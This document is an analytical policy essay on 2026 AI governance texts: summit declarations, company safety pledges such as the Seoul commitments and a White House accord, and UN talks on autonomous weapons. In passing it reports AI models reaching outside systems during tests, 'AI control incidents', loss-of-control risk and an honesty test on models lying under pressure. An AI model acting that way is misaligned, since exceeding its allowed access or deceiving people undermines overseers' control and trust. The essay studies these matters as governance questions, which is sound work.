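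The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) says very little about severe risk. It calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" and notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "rights" do not appear in the final text. The declaration gives little support to the suspicion that consensus drafting keeps everyday harms and drops extreme ones, because it does not state that AI might hurt anyone.

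Drafters made any substantive cuts to the declaration by 10 February 2026, before the summit opened. The revised version that EU governments received that day, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final text. The later changes were corrections to spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of countries. Negotiations with the EU were only starting in mid-January. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, put the matter on a working party's agenda for 22 January. That document is restricted, and no January draft of the declaration is public, so nobody outside the negotiations can check whether an earlier version was stronger or who asked for which changes.

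Two changes in wording can still be traced. Singh and colleagues describe a proposal by the "Safe and Trusted AI" working group for an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in poorer countries. It appears in both the February draft and the final declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons", under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, reports that the name changed during the negotiations. The Commons still offers tools and benchmarks, so its supporters probably lost more in wording than in substance.

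The declaration also leaves out "inclusivity", as DGA Group pointed out. The headings are again evidence that the change was deliberate. According to Singh and colleagues, one of the summit's seven working groups was on "inclusion", but the matching section of the declaration is called "Access for Social Empowerment", and the words "inclusion" and "inclusive" appear nowhere in the text. The hosts seem unlikely to have wanted this, since Prime Minister Narendra Modi made inclusivity a central theme of his own speech.

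The most likely explanation is that India changed the word to get the United States to sign. A few months earlier, the Trump administration had ordered references to diversity, equity and inclusion removed from NIST's risk framework, and people had suspected it of rejecting the Paris statement over similar language. DGA Group says outside pressure appears to have softened parts of the declaration, but does not name the government responsible. The word "safety" may be missing for a different reason, since Singh and colleagues say India did not push to include it.

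The United States signed the declaration while opposing international rules on AI. The day before it came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the Oman Observer's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the "voluntary" and "non-binding" wording made the two positions compatible. The declaration is only a few pages long, but it uses "voluntary" ten times and says six times that governments "take note" of something.

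India delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more signatures. Eighty-six countries had signed when it was released, the embassy's list has 87, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92. The EU reportedly still withheld support from some of the projects because it thought they duplicated work at the UN. Stuart Russell, who had called the Paris summit negligent, described this summit's commitments as "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build on them with binding ones.

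### What came back in November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, most of them on video, on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The participants agreed on a declaration that the French presidency calls the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Companies signed it alongside governments, which they had not done with the earlier declarations.

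The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which went online the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. That evening, Stanciuc (2026) still reported six countries in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The three extra governments may have joined late, since the declaration is open to new signatures, or the Dutch government may have listed them too soon.

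The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussions.

The declaration restores the subjects missing from the previous two. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also include risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The network of safety institutes reappears under a new name that describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The declaration also lists the company pledges from Seoul, which the 2025 statement only noted, among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation".

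The duties vary a good deal in strength:

- Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use.
- They also agree to support independent evaluation, but only where appropriate and in line with existing practices.
- All signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. In a country without such standards, this adds nothing.
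- Governments commit to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.
- On sharing reports of serious incidents, the signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism "would help".
- Governments recognize the need for clear rules on who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but they do not promise to adopt any.

The shutdown promise is the most striking, because none of the previous declarations had anything like it. It covers model operations within the developer's control. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot shut down the copies that other people run. It might also be unable to shut down a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers, although that is one of the situations where people would most want it to.

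The signatories also did not agree on when anyone should use the switch. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and does not repeat the promise made in Seoul to develop them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. A government could truthfully say that it had done more about severe risk in November 2026 than in May 2024 and still be further from a threshold.

The wording of such texts can change late, and copies of this one differ by a word. In the French and Dutch copies, the signatories describe an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification". The Canadian copy lacks "verification", which means checking that others are keeping their promises. This is one of the hardest subjects in any arms control or safety agreement. Somebody may have objected to the word, or the Canadians may just have posted an older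 version.

The 2026 declaration contains nothing on discrimination, surveillance, jobs or military AI, and it omits the phrase "human rights", which appeared in the 2025 Paris statement. In 21 months France went from a text that listed rights and omitted loss of control to one that includes loss of control but not rights. The chairs of the EU's code of practice made a similar change when they kept loss of control in the code and made discrimination optional.

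### Did more signatories mean a thinner text?

The numbers seem to support the trade-off between breadth and depth, but there are only five texts, and some details fit poorly. The texts with 28 and 27 countries addressed severe risk, those with 58 and 87 did not, and the one with six or nine covered it most extensively.

In Seoul, ten leaders issued a declaration, and a day later 27 countries made a bolder promise in a ministerial statement, agreeing to work on thresholds. The British government presented that agreement as a first. At Bletchley, a group that included both China and the United States had accepted the word "catastrophic".

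Of the 27 countries in the Seoul ministerial statement, all but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States also signed in Paris in 2025. Those 21 governments had agreed to work on thresholds nine months earlier, so they had no obvious reason to refuse a sentence that repeated the promise. The other 37 countries that signed in Paris had not signed the Seoul statement. The most important of them was China, and Hallam (2025) observed in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that its signature was a success for the hosts. China had stayed out of the Seoul agreements, and France may have expected it to reject thresholds again. But no report suggests that China asked for thresholds to be left out, and France could have kept the weaker promise to monitor old pledges without mentioning them.

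The host's agenda better explains Paris 2025. France had chosen a new theme by the time of the Seoul summit, its summit chief did not believe in catastrophic risks, and the draft was thin before most governments had decided whether to sign. The change of government in Washington explains why the United States refused to sign, but it came too late to explain France's change of theme.

The two explanations are harder to separate in New Delhi. India's own priorities account for most of the text, including its lack of attention to frontier models. But India also wanted as many signatures as possible, above all the American one, and it seems to have given up "inclusivity", a word its prime minister cared about, to get them. This fits Underdal's law, with the United States as the pivotal state even without a formal veto. It also partly fits the view that powerful participants get their way, although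 the word would not have bound the Americans to anything.

### A smaller group or a worse year?

Macron was president for both Paris texts, so the difference between them did not come from a change of government in France. Either the smaller group made a stronger text possible, or events in 2026 changed what France wanted.

Recent events clearly influenced the declaration. Macron wrote when announcing it that AI involved real risks to collective security and that people had already seen this. The signatories refer to "AI control incidents", a category that no earlier summit text had included. They also cite a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In February 2025 a French official could call such risks science fiction without much embarrassment, but that would have been difficult by November 2026, after a year of reported incidents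 involving AI agents.

The American and Chinese governments also knew about the incidents, but neither signed. In September, Trump said he would leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The same month, the two countries discussed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Bessent, who later joined the Paris discussions without signing, said Washington wanted more transparency between the world's top two AI powers. The Americans evidently took some of the danger seriously but preferred to deal with China directly.

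The United States does not object to small declarations as such. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States signed the declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, a week after the Paris meeting. The declaration concerns the theft and misuse of AI technology, which is a risk American companies face more than one they create.

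The stronger text also partly explains why the group was small. France invited the United States to the discussion and could presumably have gathered more signatures for a declaration like New Delhi's. Instead, it published what a few governments and companies would accept and left the list of signatories open. The incidents probably explain why France wanted loss of control back in the text, and France was able to restore it because it was willing to go ahead without the two leading AI powers. The drawback is that neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted any of the duties.

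The smaller group that signed in November 2026 did not restore the thresholds. France, Canada and the Netherlands had all joined the ministerial statement in Seoul, and none of the governments most likely to object signed this time. If reluctant states had been the only obstacle, this group should have been able to set a limit, or at least a new date for proposing one. The difference from Seoul is that the companies that would have to obey the limit also signed the document.

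## Company pledges: the risk is named, the limit is not

AI developers have made five main joint pledges since 2023, usually with a host who wanted to announce an agreement. Only one includes a promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, and each company decides what counts as too dangerous.

| Pledge | Testing | Outside audit | Risk thresholds | Stopping | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
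| White House commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external testing of new models | Outside testers, but no audit of the company | None | None | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Before release and, "as appropriate", during training | Outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Each company sets its own | Yes, if a company cannot bring the risk below its own threshold | None |
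| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Across languages and cultures | None | None | None | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Monitoring during training and deployment | Yes, of whether the company's controls work as intended | None | None, though companies must fix "any issues" | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | "Prudence at the frontier" | None |

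Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, first made the pledge in 2023. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five others followed that autumn, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The companies promised to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copy themselves. They also promised research on bias and privacy, so the pledge did not drop one kind of risk to include the other.

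The companies did not promise to do anything in particular after a bad test result. A developer that found its model could help someone make a pathogen would have kept its word by testing for the danger and reporting it. The promises about particular models also covered only those more powerful than the best of mid-2023, so they exempted everything the companies were already selling.

The New Delhi pledge hardly addresses severe risk. Companies promised to share anonymized statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and settings. The aim was to make AI useful in poorer countries, though the testing could also reveal serious problems, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

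### What a company promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge on 21 May 2024, and four joined later. The original group included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, although China's government stayed out of the agreements that other governments reached there. Each company promised to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before release.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them and give examples.
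3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below them.
5. "In the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can achieve this.

The fifth promise is a real stopping condition, with no exception for competition. But suppose one developer sets its threshold at a model that would help a novice kill a thousand people, and another sets it at a hundred thousand. If both build a model that would help a novice kill ten thousand, the first must stop and the second may release it, and both have kept the pledge. Each company also judges whether its own model has reached the threshold, and can change the threshold before its next release.

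The companies agreed that their thresholds should take account of advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and should align with international agreements those governments had joined. If governments had agreed on a common threshold, the commitment to align would have brought it into every company's policy. But the Paris declaration of February 2025 contained none of the proposals ministers had hoped for, so the companies had no common threshold to align with.

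The companies also had until the Paris summit to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. Several did so in the final days, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, while xAI published a draft. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that had made the pledge had published a framework by late 2025. That is a mediocre result, but much better than the governments managed on shared thresholds. It probably helped that each company could finish its document without anyone else's agreement, and that reporters could easily check who had one.

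### Twelve frameworks, no common limit

The frameworks show how much freedom the companies had. OpenAI's April 2025 policy defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. In August 2025, xAI made it a condition of release that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These criteria can't be compared on a single scale, and xAI's seems lenient, since a model could lie nearly half the time and still pass.

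*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

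Those criteria are demanding, and a low grade partly reflects the comparison with much older industries. The study also graded what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Even so, both gaps concern matters the Seoul pledge left to each company's discretion. The companies had promised to define intolerable risk, but most described it so loosely that they can still decide later what counts.

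### The promise to stop

Anthropic had made a firmer promise before Seoul. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision to TIME in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026), arguing that it would help nobody for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous line, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. It promised more regular public reports on risk instead. It would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk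 of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, found the change understandable but took it as a bad sign for the world's readiness. Painter worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, without any single moment that would cause alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to stop only matters when a company has strong reasons to continue, and anyone could have predicted in 2023 that competitors would keep going. If their progress is a good enough reason to drop the promise, it never offered much protection in a race.

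Anthropic may have been right about the consequences despite that objection. If a careful developer stops and its customers move to a careless one, the public may end up less safe. But Anthropic's remaining condition applies only when the company is in the lead, and its own leaders judge whether it is. Several developers could each sincerely believe they were slightly behind, and then none would have to slow down.

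Other companies had already said that their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers did too.

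What happened to Anthropic's pause commitment resembles Underdal's law, even though no committee discussed the commitment and nobody vetoed it. Competition, like a consensus rule, can let the least cautious developer lower what the others are willing to promise. Anthropic's complaint about testing gives some support to the view that drafters set unsettled matters aside, but weak tests are a better reason to set a cautious limit than to set none.

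### An accord drafted by a signatory

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has the best-documented origin of the five pledges. A source told the news site Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began thinking about it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*). *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

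The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These must also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

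The accord goes further than the companies' earlier pledges. In 2023, they promised that outside testers would look for flaws in models. Under the accord, an auditor examines the developer's own controls, and part of the board must hear the results. The promise about hacking also responds to recent incidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three signatories had disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests.

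But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer intended to release any model that its managers approved, the auditor would confirm that managers had approved each one. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. The signatories also agreed to ensure that any issues "are remediated", but did not say what happens to a model whose problem they cannot fix.

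The timing makes the missing limit more striking. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the meeting followed suggestions from technology executives that developers slow down or risk losing control. Six companies signed a safety document with no promise to pause under any conditions, a few weeks after company heads had publicly called for a pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known advocate of slowing down among the signatories, stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reports. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

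Khanna (2026), the Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained that Zuckerberg had written a pledge with "no penalties" and no timeline, and pointed out that airlines do not certify their own planes. The timeline complaint is now out of date. Reuters reported that, according to a White House statement on 3 December, the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could supply part of what the accord lacks if they set a level of risk that no company may exceed.

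The complaint about penalties still holds. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Londono (2026) defends this approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government. Londono considers the accord a positive step toward self-regulation but concedes that it leaves other questions about advanced AI open. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

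### Who asked for a weaker text?

Zuckerberg's role fits the view that powerful participants exclude terms that would bind them, but it is evidence of control over the agenda, not of a limit being deleted.

Earlier events in Washington reveal more about who resisted stronger terms. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every binding review of AI models proposed there had been made voluntary. By early September the administration was considering two designs for a regulator, both to be run by industry. Zuckerberg reportedly telephoned Trump about one proposal. The call does not show what he wanted, but a company head who can telephone the president about a draft has an advantage that a rights group lacks.

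The president could also be the obstacle. In May 2026 Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an order on the voluntary review of advanced models because he disliked the text, Fortune (2026) reported. He said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Several companies had planned to send executives to the ceremony, so they could presumably accept the version he rejected. He wanted a lighter text than at least some of the companies did, although the order would have placed no duty on him. He later signed a revised order without a ceremony.

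### Principles that nobody signed

The most recent pledge began with a private meeting in September 2026, when King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on a set of principles. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. The foundation published the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

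*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) presents ten principles that treat AI as an engine of progress and call for human accountability, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and prudence with frontier AI. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, under the principles, humans should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Associated Press story *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) describes the principles as an effort to head off "existential risks".

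The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Faisal (2026) points out in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that they have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. It will therefore be hard to accuse any company of breaking them. A company could call almost any release prudent, and it would be unclear whether it had ever promised prudence.

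Microsoft and Amazon took part in this process but had not signed the accord. The softer text may not be why they joined, since contributing to principles is different from signing a document beside the president, and either company may have stayed out of the accord for reasons unrelated to its content. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone suggested a firmer rule about the frontier.

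### How far companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments of 2023 to rate what all sixteen companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. This commitment is one of the more important for severe risk, because anyone who stole the weights could run a powerful model without its safeguards.

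A zero here may mean that a company has poor security or that it doesn't describe its security in public, which it might have good reasons not to do. The scores therefore measure openness as much as conduct. There is also no comparison with companies that made no pledge. OpenAI was testing models with outside experts before July 2023, so some of its high score probably reflects things it would have done anyway.

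Critics can still use a promise if it is specific enough. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation only later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge, in which it had promised public transparency about its safety work. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments. The dispute caused Google some embarrassment but cost it no money. Still, critics could not have made this accusation if the company had promised only to be prudent.

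### Many weak signatures or a few strong ones

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic model over some period. The chance that at least one does so is 65 percent. Suppose also that a strict pledge would halve a signatory's chance but only two companies would sign it, while a vague pledge would cut each signatory's chance by a twentieth and all ten would sign.

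The strict pledge lowers the overall chance to 61 percent and the vague one to 63 percent. If the vague pledge cut each developer's chance by a tenth, the two would be equally effective. Neither does much, because the strict pledge leaves eight developers unaffected and the vague one barely affects any developer. If all ten accepted the strict pledge, the overall chance would fall to 40 percent.

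The example favors the strict pledge by assuming that the two signatories keep their promise and that the other eight neither gain customers nor become more reckless as a result. Anthropic's reversal is a reason to doubt the first assumption. But the example understates the pledge's value if the two strict companies are the ones closest to building a catastrophic model, because their restraint then matters far more than their one-fifth share of the industry implies.

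A vague pledge may matter more for how legislators later use it. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became part of the EU's code of practice, and a California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The law imposes fines for violations, whereas the Seoul pledge had no penalties. But it keeps the pledge's main gap, because each developer still writes its own thresholds.

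## Military uses: excluded by scope and weakened by veto

Most of the rules described so far don't cover armed forces and intelligence services. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the UN's new AI bodies all exclude them, wholly or in large part, although autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are among the gravest risks. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a convention that lets any state block a decision. Those talks produced two texts in 2026, both of which negotiators weakened in the final hours.

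### Three texts that leave the military out

The exclusion in the AI Act grew during drafting. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 left out AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022 national governments widened the exclusion to cover defense and national security, and the final Act exempts any system used exclusively for those purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. A system that the police also use is still covered. Legislators explained in the recitals that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and that public international law is better suited to regulating weapons. The second reason is weaker because international law has no specific rules on autonomous weapons.

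The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan took part in the talks as non-members. The drafters could not include defense, because the Council's 1949 statute puts it outside the organization's powers. The draft published in early 2023 already excluded defense but otherwise covered both public bodies and private companies.

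The final text has a second exemption, for national security. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The EU had a reason to want this exemption, since it was finishing the AI Act at the same time and needed the two texts to match. Other governments with large intelligence services also had reasons to want it. The published drafts do not show who proposed the wording.

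The origin of the option on private companies is clearer. According to press accounts from January 2024, the United States led a group of governments that wanted to exclude companies unless a country chose to include them, and the European Commission resisted. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks from companies, but it can declare that it will use "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's own duties to them. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so this fits the view that powerful participants remove rules that would bind them. Rights groups opposed both changes but could not argue against them in the drafting group, which had admitted only prospective parties since early 2023, reportedly at American request.

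In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. But consensus can't fully explain these exclusions, because the EU also excluded military AI from its AI Act, which needed only a majority to pass. Governments seem to protect their freedom of action in security matters under any voting rule.

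The General Assembly has started separate talks on military AI. The first meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, was an informal exchange of views, and the United States did not attend (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain*).

### A draft three years in the making

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and 128 states are parties. In 2023 these states told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Any state could therefore veto even a list of elements that would bind nobody.

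The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft prohibited using such a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and listed ways to achieve them:

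- People assess the legal obligations involved, with due regard for ethics.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the system in time, or it can disable itself.

The last two items deal directly with loss of control, and they are more specific than anything in the summit declarations before the shutdown promise of November 2026. The group had agreed on them only provisionally, because no item would be final until all of them were settled.

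By July 2026 the draft also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability means that people can reconstruct what a system did, and explainability means that they can understand why. Brazil later said that every previous version had included reliability, predictability and traceability. However, the December draft contains none of those words, and Mexico welcomed the "introduction" of predictability, explainability and traceability in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 2 September. The wording was therefore newer than Brazil implied, though the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects already expressed much of the idea.

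Arguably the gravest omission came before the final session. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Sri Lanka and the Holy See made similar requests. The July draft had no such ban. It also dropped a restriction in earlier versions that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed might be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon struck it.

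### The last two days in September

When the final session opened on 31 August, Brazil spoke for a group of 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. Both groups considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He removed it because no available verb satisfied everyone. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The chair had no evident stake in the paragraph and said that it might return in future negotiations.

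Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea said they could accept the new version or broadly supported it. Switzerland called it the minimum, and Belgium warned against diluting it any further. The United States praised its structure but wanted to check that it stated the law correctly. Russia called it a step in the right direction that still needed work.

The group finished in a closed meeting that ran into the early hours of 5 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for nearly 15 hours. The Post cited documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as many other delegations had. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes the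 Post as saying the changes came so fast that smaller delegations were "left dizzied".

| Subject | In the drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Needed to comply with the law, with detailed measures | Kept, with fewer measures |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to a machine | Kept |
| Bias | Measures to reduce it | Kept, though Mexico wanted firmer wording |
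| Weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable operation | Required in the July draft | Removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard" in the December draft | Removed |
| Human review of targets | People assess legal obligations, especially the effects of target selection | Removed, according to the Washington Post |
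| A system that changes its own mission | Human intervention required for significant changes | Removed |
| Design and development | The rules apply at these stages too | References removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Removed by the chair on 3 September |

The deletions are well documented, although the text was not public when states agreed to it, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted. Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway described them on the record the following week, in a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The clause on mission changes was probably deleted in the last few hours of the talks. The United Nations transcript for 4 September shows that Turkey was still stating its understanding of that paragraph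 shortly before the meeting moved behind closed doors.

The evidence about who made the cuts is a little weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, but Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and neither government answered its questions. Austria, speaking publicly, blamed only "a few delegations". These accounts are still consistent with each other.

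The report that a human review requirement was deleted calls for more caution. The closest clause in the December draft has people assess legal obligations within a chain of command, but it does not require someone to check every target before an attack. Later drafts may have been stricter. Human Rights Watch also wrote that the final text covers only humanitarian law rather than all international law, but the chair described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law.

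The negotiators kept general principles and removed most of what a tester or a court could check. The ICRC complained that the report restates existing rules without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use these weapons. A government can endorse human control without changing any weapon it owns, but if it had to show that a weapon was predictable, it might have to redesign the weapon or not use it. The result fits the prediction that a consensus text will mention a grave danger but omit burdensome commitments.

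### The reasons the objecting states give

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war, and it wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. A machine that identified targets more accurately than a frightened soldier might kill fewer civilians, but a state that relies on this argument should be willing to show that its weapons are reliable.

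The American objection was more technical. On 3 September the US delegate said that the text must state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle, and pointed out that states are party to different treaties. The chair acknowledged that some states did not regard words such as "predictable" as agreed terms of humanitarian law. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, and said it did not want a report to imply that such rules bound it anyway. The United States, India and Israel have not ratified the protocol either.

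This is a reasonable argument for being careful with the prohibition on unpredictable effects, but a weaker one for removing predictability altogether. Before an attack, commanders must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and they cannot do that if they don't know what the weapon will do. The argument is weakest for removing the reference to ethics, because nobody had presented "due regard for ethical considerations" as existing law. Under the American delegate's test, the group could have kept these items and labeled them as recommendations.

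The United States also said that the group had run out of time on some subjects, such as when states should review a modified weapon. Norway, which wanted more, said that several measures had not reached "sufficient maturity". Both statements give some support to the view that drafters set unsettled matters aside. But the ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable systems had had broad support throughout the three years. Further delay also benefits the states already developing the weapons.

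India worried about obstructing legitimate research and stigmatizing new technology, and noted that states face different "security realities". Turkey opposed any binding instrument and any reading of "control" as constant human supervision. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge what kind of document might follow.

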